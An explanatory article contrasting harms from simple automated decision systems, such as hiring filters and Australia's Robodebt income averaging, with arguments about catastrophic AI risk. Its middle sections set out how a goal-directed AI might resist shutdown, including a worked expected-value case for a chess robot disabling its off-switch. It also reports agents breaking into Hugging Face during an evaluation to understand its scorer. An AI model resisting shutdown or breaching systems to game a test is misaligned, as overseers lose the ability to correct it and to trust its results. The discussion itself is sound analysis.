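# Harm from Ordinary Automated Decision Systems and the Debate over Catastrophic AI Risk

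## What is the disagreement about?

A decision system is software whose output determines, or strongly influences, how an institution such as an employer, welfare office, hospital or bank treats people. It can affect who gets a job interview, whose benefit claim is investigated for fraud, or which patients get extra care. Many of these systems consist of little more than a formula and a database. They don't converse or make plans, but some have seriously harmed large numbers of people.

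Since 2023, there has been much publicity about a different worry, that far more capable AI systems might escape human control and cause a disaster for a whole society, or even human extinction. Some critics think this worry draws the public's attention to the wrong danger. Many people who hold it reply that they care about both dangers. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what deserves attention first, and they often use the same words to mean different things.

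### A job application, ranked by software

Chief Talent Officer's *Set the AI influence ceiling before your tools set it for you* (2026) describes a hypothetical case that would be familiar to many personnel departments. A company advertises a job and 600 people apply. Screening software ranks them, marks 450 as weak matches and removes those 450 from the hiring manager's queue. The manager reads the other 150 applications, interviews eight people and makes an offer. The manager makes the final choice, but no one reads the applications of the three-quarters of applicants the software removed.

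Companies rarely hand over that much authority in one step. Chief Talent Officer describes a sequence in which a tool first summarises CVs and later ranks them. Then somebody sets a cutoff because there are too many applications to handle, and eventually the cutoff triggers rejection emails. One example of such volume is Goldman Sachs, where 360,000 people applied for 2,600 internships in 2025, or about 138 for each place, according to a USA TODAY report in Money Talks News' *It’s a ‘Paradox’*.

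Ranking software commonly takes one of three forms:

- A fixed rule is a condition that somebody wrote down, such as "reject anyone with less than two years' experience". An applicant who wants to know why she failed can, in principle, read the rule.
- A statistical score is a number that a program calculates from past cases, to predict an outcome or to rank one person against others. The developer supplies records of earlier applicants along with what became of them. The program works out which features went with success and how much weight to give each, then applies those weights to the next applicant.
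- A language model's judgement comes from the kind of program that runs a chatbot, which developers train on huge quantities of text. The employer supplies a job description and a CV or a set of interview answers, and the model produces an assessment.

Mondaq's *Using AI In Recruitment*, a guide for British employers, describes the first two as tools that filter CVs against criteria that the employer has defined or that the system has inferred from previous hiring. HireVue's interview software is an example of the third. More than 60 of the 100 largest American companies use the HireVue platform. A HireVue representative told USA TODAY that the software does not class answers as good or bad and that a recruiter always makes the final decision. Even if that is right, the software is a decision system because it shapes what the recruiter sees.

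The form affects how easily anyone can check the result. A fixed rule gives the same CV the same answer every time, but Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. A single product can also combine forms, using a rule to reject applicants without a work permit, a score to rank the rest and a language model to write the summary that the manager reads.

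### Proxies and false positives

Developers can't directly measure how well an applicant will do a job, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A scoring system trained on past hiring decisions uses an applicant's similarity to previous hires as its proxy. If the employer used to favour men, or graduates of a few universities, the system will tend to favour them too. Proxies also carry unintended information. Mondaq gives the example of graduation dates and years of experience, which a tool may treat as signs of suitability but which also reveal roughly how old the applicant is.

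*AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes a health system that tried to allocate care by need, using the cost of past care as a proxy. Less money had historically gone to Black patients, so the software discriminated against them, although its designers did not intend it to.

A false positive is a person whom a system wrongly flags. In the hiring case the flag means "weak match", so every capable applicant among the 450 is a false positive. If the flag were right nine times in ten, there would be 45 of them. The hiring manager would never meet them and would have no sign that the tool had made a mistake. In a benefits office, a false positive might be an honest claimant whom the software marks as a fraud. The harm there can be much worse than a missed interview. The Dutch tax authority, for example, wrongly demanded large sums from tens of thousands of families.

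Present harm means damage of this sort, which deployed systems are already doing to identifiable people.

### Two framings

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, such as mass death or a loss of human control over powerful AI systems. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might kill far fewer people and still count as existential. Whether a loss of control over AI would be existential depends on whether people could regain control. The distinction matters because evidence that AI might contribute to a very large disaster is not by itself evidence that it might cause human extinction.

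People who put present harm first start from identifiable victims. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, expressed this view in May 2023, after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. They wrote that the risks are "real and here now" and that experts had been warning of them for years (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023). On this view, regulators already know a good deal about what goes wrong and who is responsible (the companies and agencies that build and use the software), and can act today.

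Supporters of the catastrophic-risk framing see the possibility of catastrophe as the main reason to worry about AI. They argue that systems are quickly becoming more capable, that nobody yet knows how to make them reliably do what their designers intend, and that a society cannot learn from a mistake it does not survive. If they are right, waiting for documented victims is a poor policy, and even a modest probability of catastrophe justifies a lot of effort to prevent it. The weakness of this position is that much of the evidence concerns systems that do not exist yet. Readers therefore have to judge chains of argument, whereas those who focus on present harms can often point to an audit or a court ruling.

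The two sides differ in how they rank their concerns, and a person can accept most of the facts on both sides. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but still puts more urgent harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources.

### How the dispute took shape

The modern argument about catastrophe owes a great deal to *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* singles the book out among earlier warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. The journalist Mark O'Connell spent months among Bostrom's circle a decade ago and came away unconvinced, but his *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) sets out the reasoning plainly. An AI might far exceed human intelligence and keep improving itself. If the goals its makers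 gave it left out human welfare, it could cause a catastrophe while pursuing them. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine instructed to make as many paper clips as possible. It has no malice, but its instructions give it no reason to stop, so it turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips.

Two other books examined automated systems that institutions already used to help make decisions about people. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote about scoring models in schools, hiring, lending and policing. She used the title term for models that are opaque, operate at large scale and do damage. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks reported on three American systems: automated welfare eligibility in Indiana, a registry that ranked homeless people for housing in Los Angeles, and a score for the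 risk of child neglect and abuse around Pittsburgh. None of these systems resembled a superintelligence. Writers in the two traditions had different subjects and could largely ignore each other for some years.

The two concerns came into open conflict in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk. Its questions ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. Its policy requests included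 audits, liability for harm and ways to mark synthetic media, all of which a critic of ordinary decision systems might also want.

The letter's first footnote listed Bostrom's book next to a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned about large language models on quite different grounds. They did not welcome the citation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She also thought the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

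All four published a joint reply on 31 March through DAIR Institute (2023), a research group Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including the marking of synthetic media. But they objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the software can do, encourages people to trust it, and shifts responsibility from the companies that build it to the product. They blamed longtermism, a school of ethics that gives great weight to the far future, for drawing attention away from three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called for rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and wanted the people most affected by the systems to have a say.

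The reply slightly overstated its case in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since the letter included questions about propaganda and jobs and a request for liability. The four had a point about emphasis, because the letter's one urgent demand concerned future models and would have left every deployed system running. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, answered the charge of indifference the same day. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) listed discrimination, misinformation and effects on labour among harms that deserve work, and called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive challenges".

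Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause or give a probability or date. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention present harm, but the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the damage that people around the world were already feeling.

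In an early reply, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they believed, as most probably did, that such a system was some way off, then other AI risks were more urgent and should come first. The three also argued that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could do the feared damage much earlier than an AI acting alone. Their argument is stronger for calling the other risks more urgent than for calling them more important, since a distant danger can still need years of preparation. In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk helps technology firms and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly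 (2023) answered the editorial in July in *Nature and the Machines*; Price had signed the pause letter.

Many of these people don't fit neatly into either camp. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. That summer they argued that both kinds of danger have the same causes: designers cannot make AI reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards those who deploy it too soon. Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme future risks to stay in the conversation without dominating it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the pause letter in 2023, but by September 2026 he was complaining, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse.

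The dispute had revived that month after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) was among the replies that called such warnings a distraction from present harm.

### Three separate questions

Much of the argument runs together three questions that have independent answers.

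People disagree about whether a system needs goals or self-awareness to cause serious harm. A goal-directed system chooses actions by how far they advance some outcome, and tries a different one when something blocks it. A self-aware system would have experience or a sense of itself. The cutoff that removed 450 applicants has neither goals nor self-awareness. Bostrom's paper-clip machine has a goal, but the story doesn't require it to be conscious.

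One question is how much harm automated decision systems cause now. Answering it requires counting the people affected, measuring how badly they are harmed, and comparing the results with those of the human decisions that the software replaced. The amount of present harm does not determine how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The distraction argument is that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention and resources from present harm. It concerns the behaviour of newspapers, legislatures and funders, so researchers can test it without knowing whether AI will ever threaten anyone's survival. Whether the danger is real or imaginary, talk of it could either take money from other work or leave that work unaffected.

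## Must an AI system have goals or self-awareness to do serious harm?

An AI system can do serious harm without goals or self-awareness. A formula that wrongly stops someone's benefits has neither. Goals matter in one particular argument, about a capable system that works against people who try to correct it or switch it off. Such a system would need goals because it would have to choose its actions for their effects, but it wouldn't need to be aware of anything.

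### Four properties

The 2023 pause letter and its critics' reply both used the word "minds", which could make their disagreement seem to be about whether machines have them. The word combines self-awareness, goals (outcomes that a system keeps pursuing when something blocks it) and capability (the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them). It also obscures a fourth property, authority, which is the power an institution gives to a system's output. For example, an institution might keep a score as a note in a file or use the same score to issue an automatic refusal.

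| System | Self-awareness | Goal | Capability | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | A set temperature, in a minimal sense | One sensor and one switch | Control of a heater |
| Fraud-flagging rule | None | None | Comparing two numbers | Anything from a query to a stopped payment |
| Chess program | None that anyone has found | Winning, within the game | Superhuman at chess, nil elsewhere | Choosing a move |
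| AI agent | Disputed | The task its user sets | Broad, but uneven | The accounts and tools its operator allows it |

Here, "AI agent" means a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, searching the web or using other software.

### Harm from a rule with no goal

A benefits office might flag any claimant whose declared income is more than 10 per cent below the figure that employers reported. This rule only compares two numbers, which a pocket calculator could do. If a dishonest claimant makes the numbers match, the rule doesn't look for the fraud elsewhere, so it has no goal in the sense used here.

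Suppose software that checks benefit claims flags 2,000 people, of whom 600 are honest claimants whose employers filed the wrong figures. One office asks all 2,000 for payslips and keeps paying them while it waits. The 600 each lose an afternoon. Another office treats the flag as proof of fraud, stops the payments and demands money back, and some of its 600 can no longer pay their rent. Both offices run the same software and get the same errors, so the difference in harm comes entirely from how they treat a flag. Several governments have run benefit checks like the second office's.

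How dangerous a thermostat is depends on what it controls. A stuck sensor would leave a living room cold for an evening, but in a ward for premature babies it could kill. A chess program that beats every human player is far more capable than a thermostat, but it is harmless as long as its output only moves a piece.

Serious harm requires neither a goal nor much capability, but the system's output must have some effect on the world. Ordinary decision systems have that effect because an institution grants them authority, which it can also withdraw. A very capable agent might be different. It could obtain access that nobody had given it, for example by finding a password, and its capability would then partly replace the need for authority. People who worry about catastrophe mostly have this possibility in mind, and they need to explain why a system would do such a thing.

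### Why awareness makes no difference to the danger

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on how to keep control of advanced AI, Russell argues that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". He imagines someone analysing a program and discovering that, once running, it will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. Learning that running the program also creates a form of machine consciousness would not change that prediction, because it was based on the code.

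Equally, if somebody told you that the program was certainly not conscious, you would have no reason to feel safer. The thought experiment assumes that we can inspect a program and find its plan, which nobody can yet do with the billions of numbers that make up a large language model. This makes it hard to predict what the model will do, but knowing whether it is conscious would not help us predict it.

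Awareness matters a great deal to other questions, such as whether a system can suffer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of why people attribute human qualities to AI, describes how psychologists distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. People can attribute agency to a machine without also attributing experience to it.

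Neither side's argument depends on AI systems being self-aware. Those who put present harm first often describe software that nobody thinks is conscious. On the other side, Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that catastrophe would not require an "emergent consciousness" that invents its own objectives, because people will have supplied the objectives. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the catastrophic-risk framing because machines aren't conscious, or to treat a chatbot's talk of fearing death as strong evidence that the danger is real.

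### From a bad objective to a conflict with people

The best-known argument that an AI system might turn against people took shape over about a decade. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made an early version of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom refined it four years later in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and Russell brought it to a wider public. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

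1. People give a system an objective that leaves out something they care about.
2. The system predicts the results of the actions open to it and picks whichever best advances the objective. **Goal-directed behaviour becomes necessary at this step.**
3. Certain subgoals help with almost any objective, such as staying switched on and acquiring money or computing power. The system adopts them for that reason.
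4. People try to correct the system or switch it off, or they want the same resources, so they are now in its way.
5. If the system is capable enough, it gets its way and people lose control of it.

Russell uses the term "standard model" for the usual method of building AI, in which engineers specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He traces the worry about this method to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure we gave it the purpose we really want. King Midas made the same kind of mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, which left him unable to eat.

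Ordinary decision systems can already cause harm through a bad objective. The health-care software that Brauner and Chan described used past spending in place of medical need, and that was enough to harm Black patients. But the software didn't protect its objective. It gave each patient a number, and the hospital acted on it. The software could not model what would happen if someone replaced the formula, so it had no basis for preventing that.

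The software that chooses what people see on social media is closer to the borderline. As Russell points out, it isn't particularly intelligent, but it influences billions of people. He argues that a program rewarded for clicks will learn to change its users, because people with more extreme opinions click more predictably. That would require the program to optimise over a long series of clicks, so that a small shift in a reader's opinions today can lead to more clicks next month. If it picks each item only for its chance of an immediate click, changing users' opinions brings no extra reward. Russell also blames such software for the resurgence of fascism and other political upheavals, but the mechanism he describes is not enough to support that much larger claim.

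### The chess robot and its plug

Omohundro's favourite example is a robot whose only objective is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he notes that when nervous onlookers ask about safety, roboticists often answer that they can always unplug the machine. But an unplugged robot can't win any more games, so a robot that maximises expected wins will look for a way to prevent the unplugging. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it will have a reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in its objective counts against hurting him.

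Expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, makes the reasoning easier to check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot will win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and that there is a 50 per cent chance someone will unplug it. If it simply plays chess, its expected total is 500 wins. If it spends some time disabling the switch, it wins ten fewer games but reduces the chance of being unplugged to 1 per cent. Its expected total is then 0.99 × 990, or about 980 wins, so it disables the switch.

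In general, suppose V is the number of future wins, c is the number of those wins the robot gives up by resisting, p is the chance it is unplugged if it doesn't resist, and q is the chance it is unplugged if it does. The robot resists whenever (1 − q)(V − c) is greater than (1 − p)V. Survival isn't part of the robot's objective and matters only as a means of winning games.

The same calculation shows when the robot would leave the switch alone. If the chance of somebody unplugging it were half of one per cent, playing on would be worth 995 wins, more than resisting would be worth. Designers could also add a penalty equivalent to 600 wins for interfering with the switch, which would reduce the value of resisting to about 380. Omohundro doubts that such patches would hold for long. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that an intelligent system would treat a barrier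 as a problem to solve. If its designers made it averse to changing its own code, for instance, it might build another program to do the forbidden work.

Other subgoals follow in the same way. The robot would resist any attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It would have a reason to rob banks, because it could use the money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and a reason to break into computers, because it could use the extra computing power to search for better moves. Omohundro calls these drives and defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

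Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that people feel and struggle to resist. He points out that most people fill in a tax return every year because failing to would get in the way of other things they want, and nobody says they have a drive to do it. He replaces Omohundro's drives with two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to calculate digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

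He then describes how a machine could come into conflict with people, who could threaten its plans and are made of matter it could use. A machine calculating pi might cooperate with us as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it calculated that a world without people would produce more, its behaviour would change at once. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to show that such a machine is safe by watching it behave well.

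The last step, from conflict to defeat, needs separate support, because a system could try to resist being switched off and fail. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) show that the reasoning behind the extinction scenario usually relies on a further assumption, that an AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Evidence that present systems sometimes pursue subgoals supports the middle of the argument but not that assumption. Swoboda and colleagues also distinguish this route to extinction from accidents and deliberate misuse, in which the AI needs no harmful goal of its own.

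Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He would build a machine to pursue what people want while leaving it uncertain what that is. When the owner of such a chess robot reaches for the plug, the robot gains evidence that the owner doesn't want more chess, so it calculates that switching off is the better choice. The remedy depends on the robot learning what people want from how they behave, which is hard when people are inconsistent and disagree.

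### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think people with such fears confuse intelligence with a human appetite for power. Russell quotes both in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Pinker complains that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. LeCun says that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless we build one in. Evolution gave us rivalry and fear of death because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and machines don't have that history.

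This is a fair criticism of many films, but it doesn't apply to the chess robot, which has no wish to dominate anybody and no fear of death. Russell replies that a machine will avoid being switched off because it can't achieve its objective afterwards. His joking version about a robot sent on an errand, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," appears in the notes to an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

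Bostrom had agreed with part of the objection before Russell answered it. He wrote that some artificial agents might not value their own survival for its own sake, and that it would be wrong to expect them to have human passions. But he thinks many would still value survival as a means to their goals. So the disagreement is about how strong these reasons to survive would be in a real system, and whether designers could reliably outweigh them.

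Russell goes too far when he says that a machine will have these desires as subgoals of *any* objective we give it. A robot told to switch itself off at noon has no reason to be running at one o'clock. Bostrom, by contrast, assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future, and he accepts that an agent may not think more resources worth gathering if they are hard to get or if rivals of similar power already hold them.

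Omohundro's claim that almost every sufficiently powerful AI will come to act as a consistent maximiser is also open to question. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles for ever, spending money on each trip without ending up better off. Omohundro argues that a system able to improve itself would try to remove such weaknesses until it behaved like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. But as Bostrom observes of a similar argument about inconsistent beliefs, an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them, so removing them isn't always worth the effort.

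In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the convergence thesis on agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rational choice favours some of the expected behaviour, including preserving one's desires and keeping options open. He did not find a general tendency towards the rest of Bostrom's list, and concluded that the result gives only weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. Nobody will choose an AI's goals at random, so the result can't be used to predict what a particular company's system will do, but it does show that the subgoals don't follow automatically from being rational.

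Another objection concerns the range of actions a program can consider. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, points out that a chess program searches through positions on a chessboard. More computing power lets it search more positions, but it will never come across the option of disabling a switch, because its objective has no meaning outside the game. On this view, Omohundro made his chess player dangerous by giving it a much larger set of actions without saying so.

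The objection is right about ordinary chess programs. It is weaker against Omohundro, whose 2008 abstract is about "sufficiently advanced" systems, though he encouraged the misreading by insisting that even chess robots could be harmful. The post's author also concedes that the danger returns when a system can act more widely, and says that if we teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, we shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. That sounded like a strange thing to build in 2018, but companies now sell agents designed to take a wider range of actions, including running commands and sending messages on a user's behalf.

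### What it means to have a goal

The same blog post argues that no current program has goals, and that programs only carry out the goals of their programmers. The author still accepts talk of a program's goals as a useful shorthand, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Dennett's intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and working out what it ought to do given them. He contrasted this with predicting from the laws of physics or from the system's design. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalls a programmer complaining that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The program contained no such instruction, but the remark described a pattern in how it played and was useful for guessing its next move.

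On this account, to ask whether a system has a goal is partly to ask whether treating it as if it had one improves our predictions. The four examples give different answers:

- We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, but this predicts nothing that we couldn't get from knowing that it switches the heater on below 20.
- The fraud rule does worse. Someone who thought it "wanted" to catch cheats would expect it to look for new tricks, and would be wrong.
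- With a strong chess program the stance is very hard to do without. Nobody can follow its millions of calculations, but anybody can predict that it will take an undefended queen if doing so helps it win. The prediction stops working at the edge of the board.
- With an AI agent the stance can work across many settings. If a website refuses an agent's request, a user can reasonably expect it to try another site.

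In Russell's technical sense, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, which he says can include a thermostat. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence, although people still set its objectives and limits. Neither their term nor the argument about subgoals assumes humanlike intentions or moral responsibility. The argument requires a system that reliably finds ways around obstacles to an outcome. Such a system could resist being switched off whether we call the outcome a real goal or a useful fiction.

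METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a July cyber-security evaluation, apparently to understand how its scorer worked. This behaviour was goal-directed in the sense used here, but it does not show whether the agents were aware of anything.

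One weakness of the intentional stance is that people adopt it much too readily. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which viewers watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described a story of pursuit and escape. They also mention ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding based on very simple replies. A description in terms of goals deserves trust when it correctly predicts behaviour in new situations, but much less when it only explains past behaviour.

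The most important test for the catastrophic argument is how long a goal lasts. An agent might pursue a task stubbornly for an hour and have no goal after the task ends. It could still have a reason to resist interruption during that hour, but much less reason to gather resources for the distant future. We can't tell from one success at getting around an obstacle whether an agent has goals that outlast its task.

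### Systems that do not work

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell all worry about machines that are good at achieving the goals they are given. By contrast, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many deployed AI systems don't do what their makers claim. They also argue that debates about AI ethics tend to assume the technology works and then ask whether its use is fair or wise. When a broken system wrongly accuses someone, that assumption overlooks the malfunction that caused the harm.

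Some failures of automated decision systems come from tasks that no software could do, such as detecting criminality in a face. Others come from bad engineering, or appear only after deployment, when the system meets people and conditions that its developers didn't test. Sometimes the seller has exaggerated or invented what the product can do. None of these failures requires the system to have a goal, and several happen because it can't do its task. They are dangerous because an institution believed the claims about the system and gave its output more authority than the system's performance justified.

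The two problems call for different responses. If a fraud rule is wrong about 600 people, a more accurate rule will usually harm fewer of them, but making a chess robot more competent makes matters worse if it has a bad objective and a motive to protect it. Raji and colleagues want sellers to show that their products work, and they point to existing tools in consumer-protection and product-liability law. Those tools suit a faulty screening product well, but they would do less about a system that passed every test of competence and had the wrong objective.

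Raji and colleagues show that nobody has to wait for a very intelligent machine before asking whether an AI system is safe to use. The first thing to find out about a system that decides who receives a benefit is whether its decisions are correct. Their argument is not a reason to dismiss the danger from advanced AI, although some people use it that way, reasoning that software that can't do simple jobs is unlikely to take over the world. Different products fail for different reasons, so a badly made benefits rule is no guide to what the best AI agents can do. A single system can also be both skilled and unreliable. For example, it may find its way round an obstacle without recognising that the obstacle was there for a reason.

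## How did automated benefit checks harm so many people?

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Each government then demanded money from large numbers of people who owed nothing, or much less than it claimed, and left them to prove the claim wrong. Some of this software did little more than divide one number by another, and none of it had goals of its own.

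### Robodebt's averaging

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Claimants declared their income to the department each fortnight, and the tax office could supply the annual pay that their employers had reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme's software spread a person's annual pay evenly over the fortnights of the year and checked whether the result was higher than the income the person had declared. If it was, the department asked the person to explain the difference. Anyone who couldn't do so received a demand for repayment.

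Australian law bases each payment on what the claimant earned in that fortnight, so that people get help when they have no money coming in. An annual income total doesn't show how much someone earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, loses her job and claims benefit for the second half, truthfully declaring no income. The year has 26 fortnights, so Robodebt's averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Under a simplified benefit rule that ignores the first A$150 of fortnightly income and removes 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that, an income of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit by half of A$850, or A$425. Over 13 fortnights she would appear to owe A$5,525, when she actually owes nothing. Robodebt also added a 10 per cent penalty to many debts, which in her case would be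 another A$552.50.

Averaging gives the right answer for somebody with steady pay. If another claimant earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year and hid it while claiming benefit for the second half, he really would owe A$5,525. The software has the same annual figure for both people, so it can't tell them apart. It would get the woman's case right if her employer had reported the dates of her job, but employers only had to report the financial year. The mistakes therefore affected people who had moved in and out of work, a common reason for claiming benefits.

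### An unanswered letter became a debt

The department had compared tax records with claimants' declarations for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission's overview chapter, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the older procedure. Staff picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department raised a debt only after this review.

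Robodebt removed human officers from most cases. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, opening as many cases in a week as its staff had previously reviewed in a year. Claimants had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some of their employers had gone out of business. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the legal power to obtain these documents itself. Instead, it left claimants, who had less money and fewer records, to prove or disprove the debts.

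The department knew from its 2015 pilots that many people wouldn't reply, because only about 40 per cent had made contact. At that rate, 12,000 of each week's 20,000 letters would go unanswered, and the software would then average the person's pay and produce a debt wherever the result was too high. Some letters went to addresses people had left years before. An unanswered letter had meant more work for the officer under the old procedure, but under Robodebt it closed the case in the department's favour, so the department had little reason to make sure that people received or understood its letters. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website.

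Replying could be just as bad. The website showed people their total pay for the year and asked whether it was right. Many truthfully confirmed it without being warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged pay against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, according to its figures in barnoldlaw's copy of the chapter.

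Robodebt's debt notices didn't explain how the debt was calculated, so claimants who suspected a mistake had no easy way to find it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that whenever government automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek a review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that agencies publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

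### Why it took four years to stop

Before the scheme began, officials had good reason to think averaging was unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

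By January 2017 the press had published many stories about wrong debts and had reported a young man's suicide. The government defended the scheme. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the scheme's rules met the legal requirements, and ministers cited his report for years. When members of the appeals tribunal overturned individual debts because averaging couldn't prove them, the department recalculated those debts but kept averaging everyone else's pay. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

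Two claimants, Masterton and Amato, forced a change by taking their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, wrote that averaged pay could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged pay alone.

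The Australian government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts that the Royal Commission put at A$1.751 billion. These figures probably overlap, because *Accountability and justice*, a submission that called for the commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in debts against some 433,000 people, including the amount already repaid. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but income averaging couldn't show which ones or by how much.

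A first class action led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers then appealed against that settlement, citing new evidence. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the terms of the replacement settlement, which the parties agreed to in 2025 and the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides another A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress, including cancelled debts, at about A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

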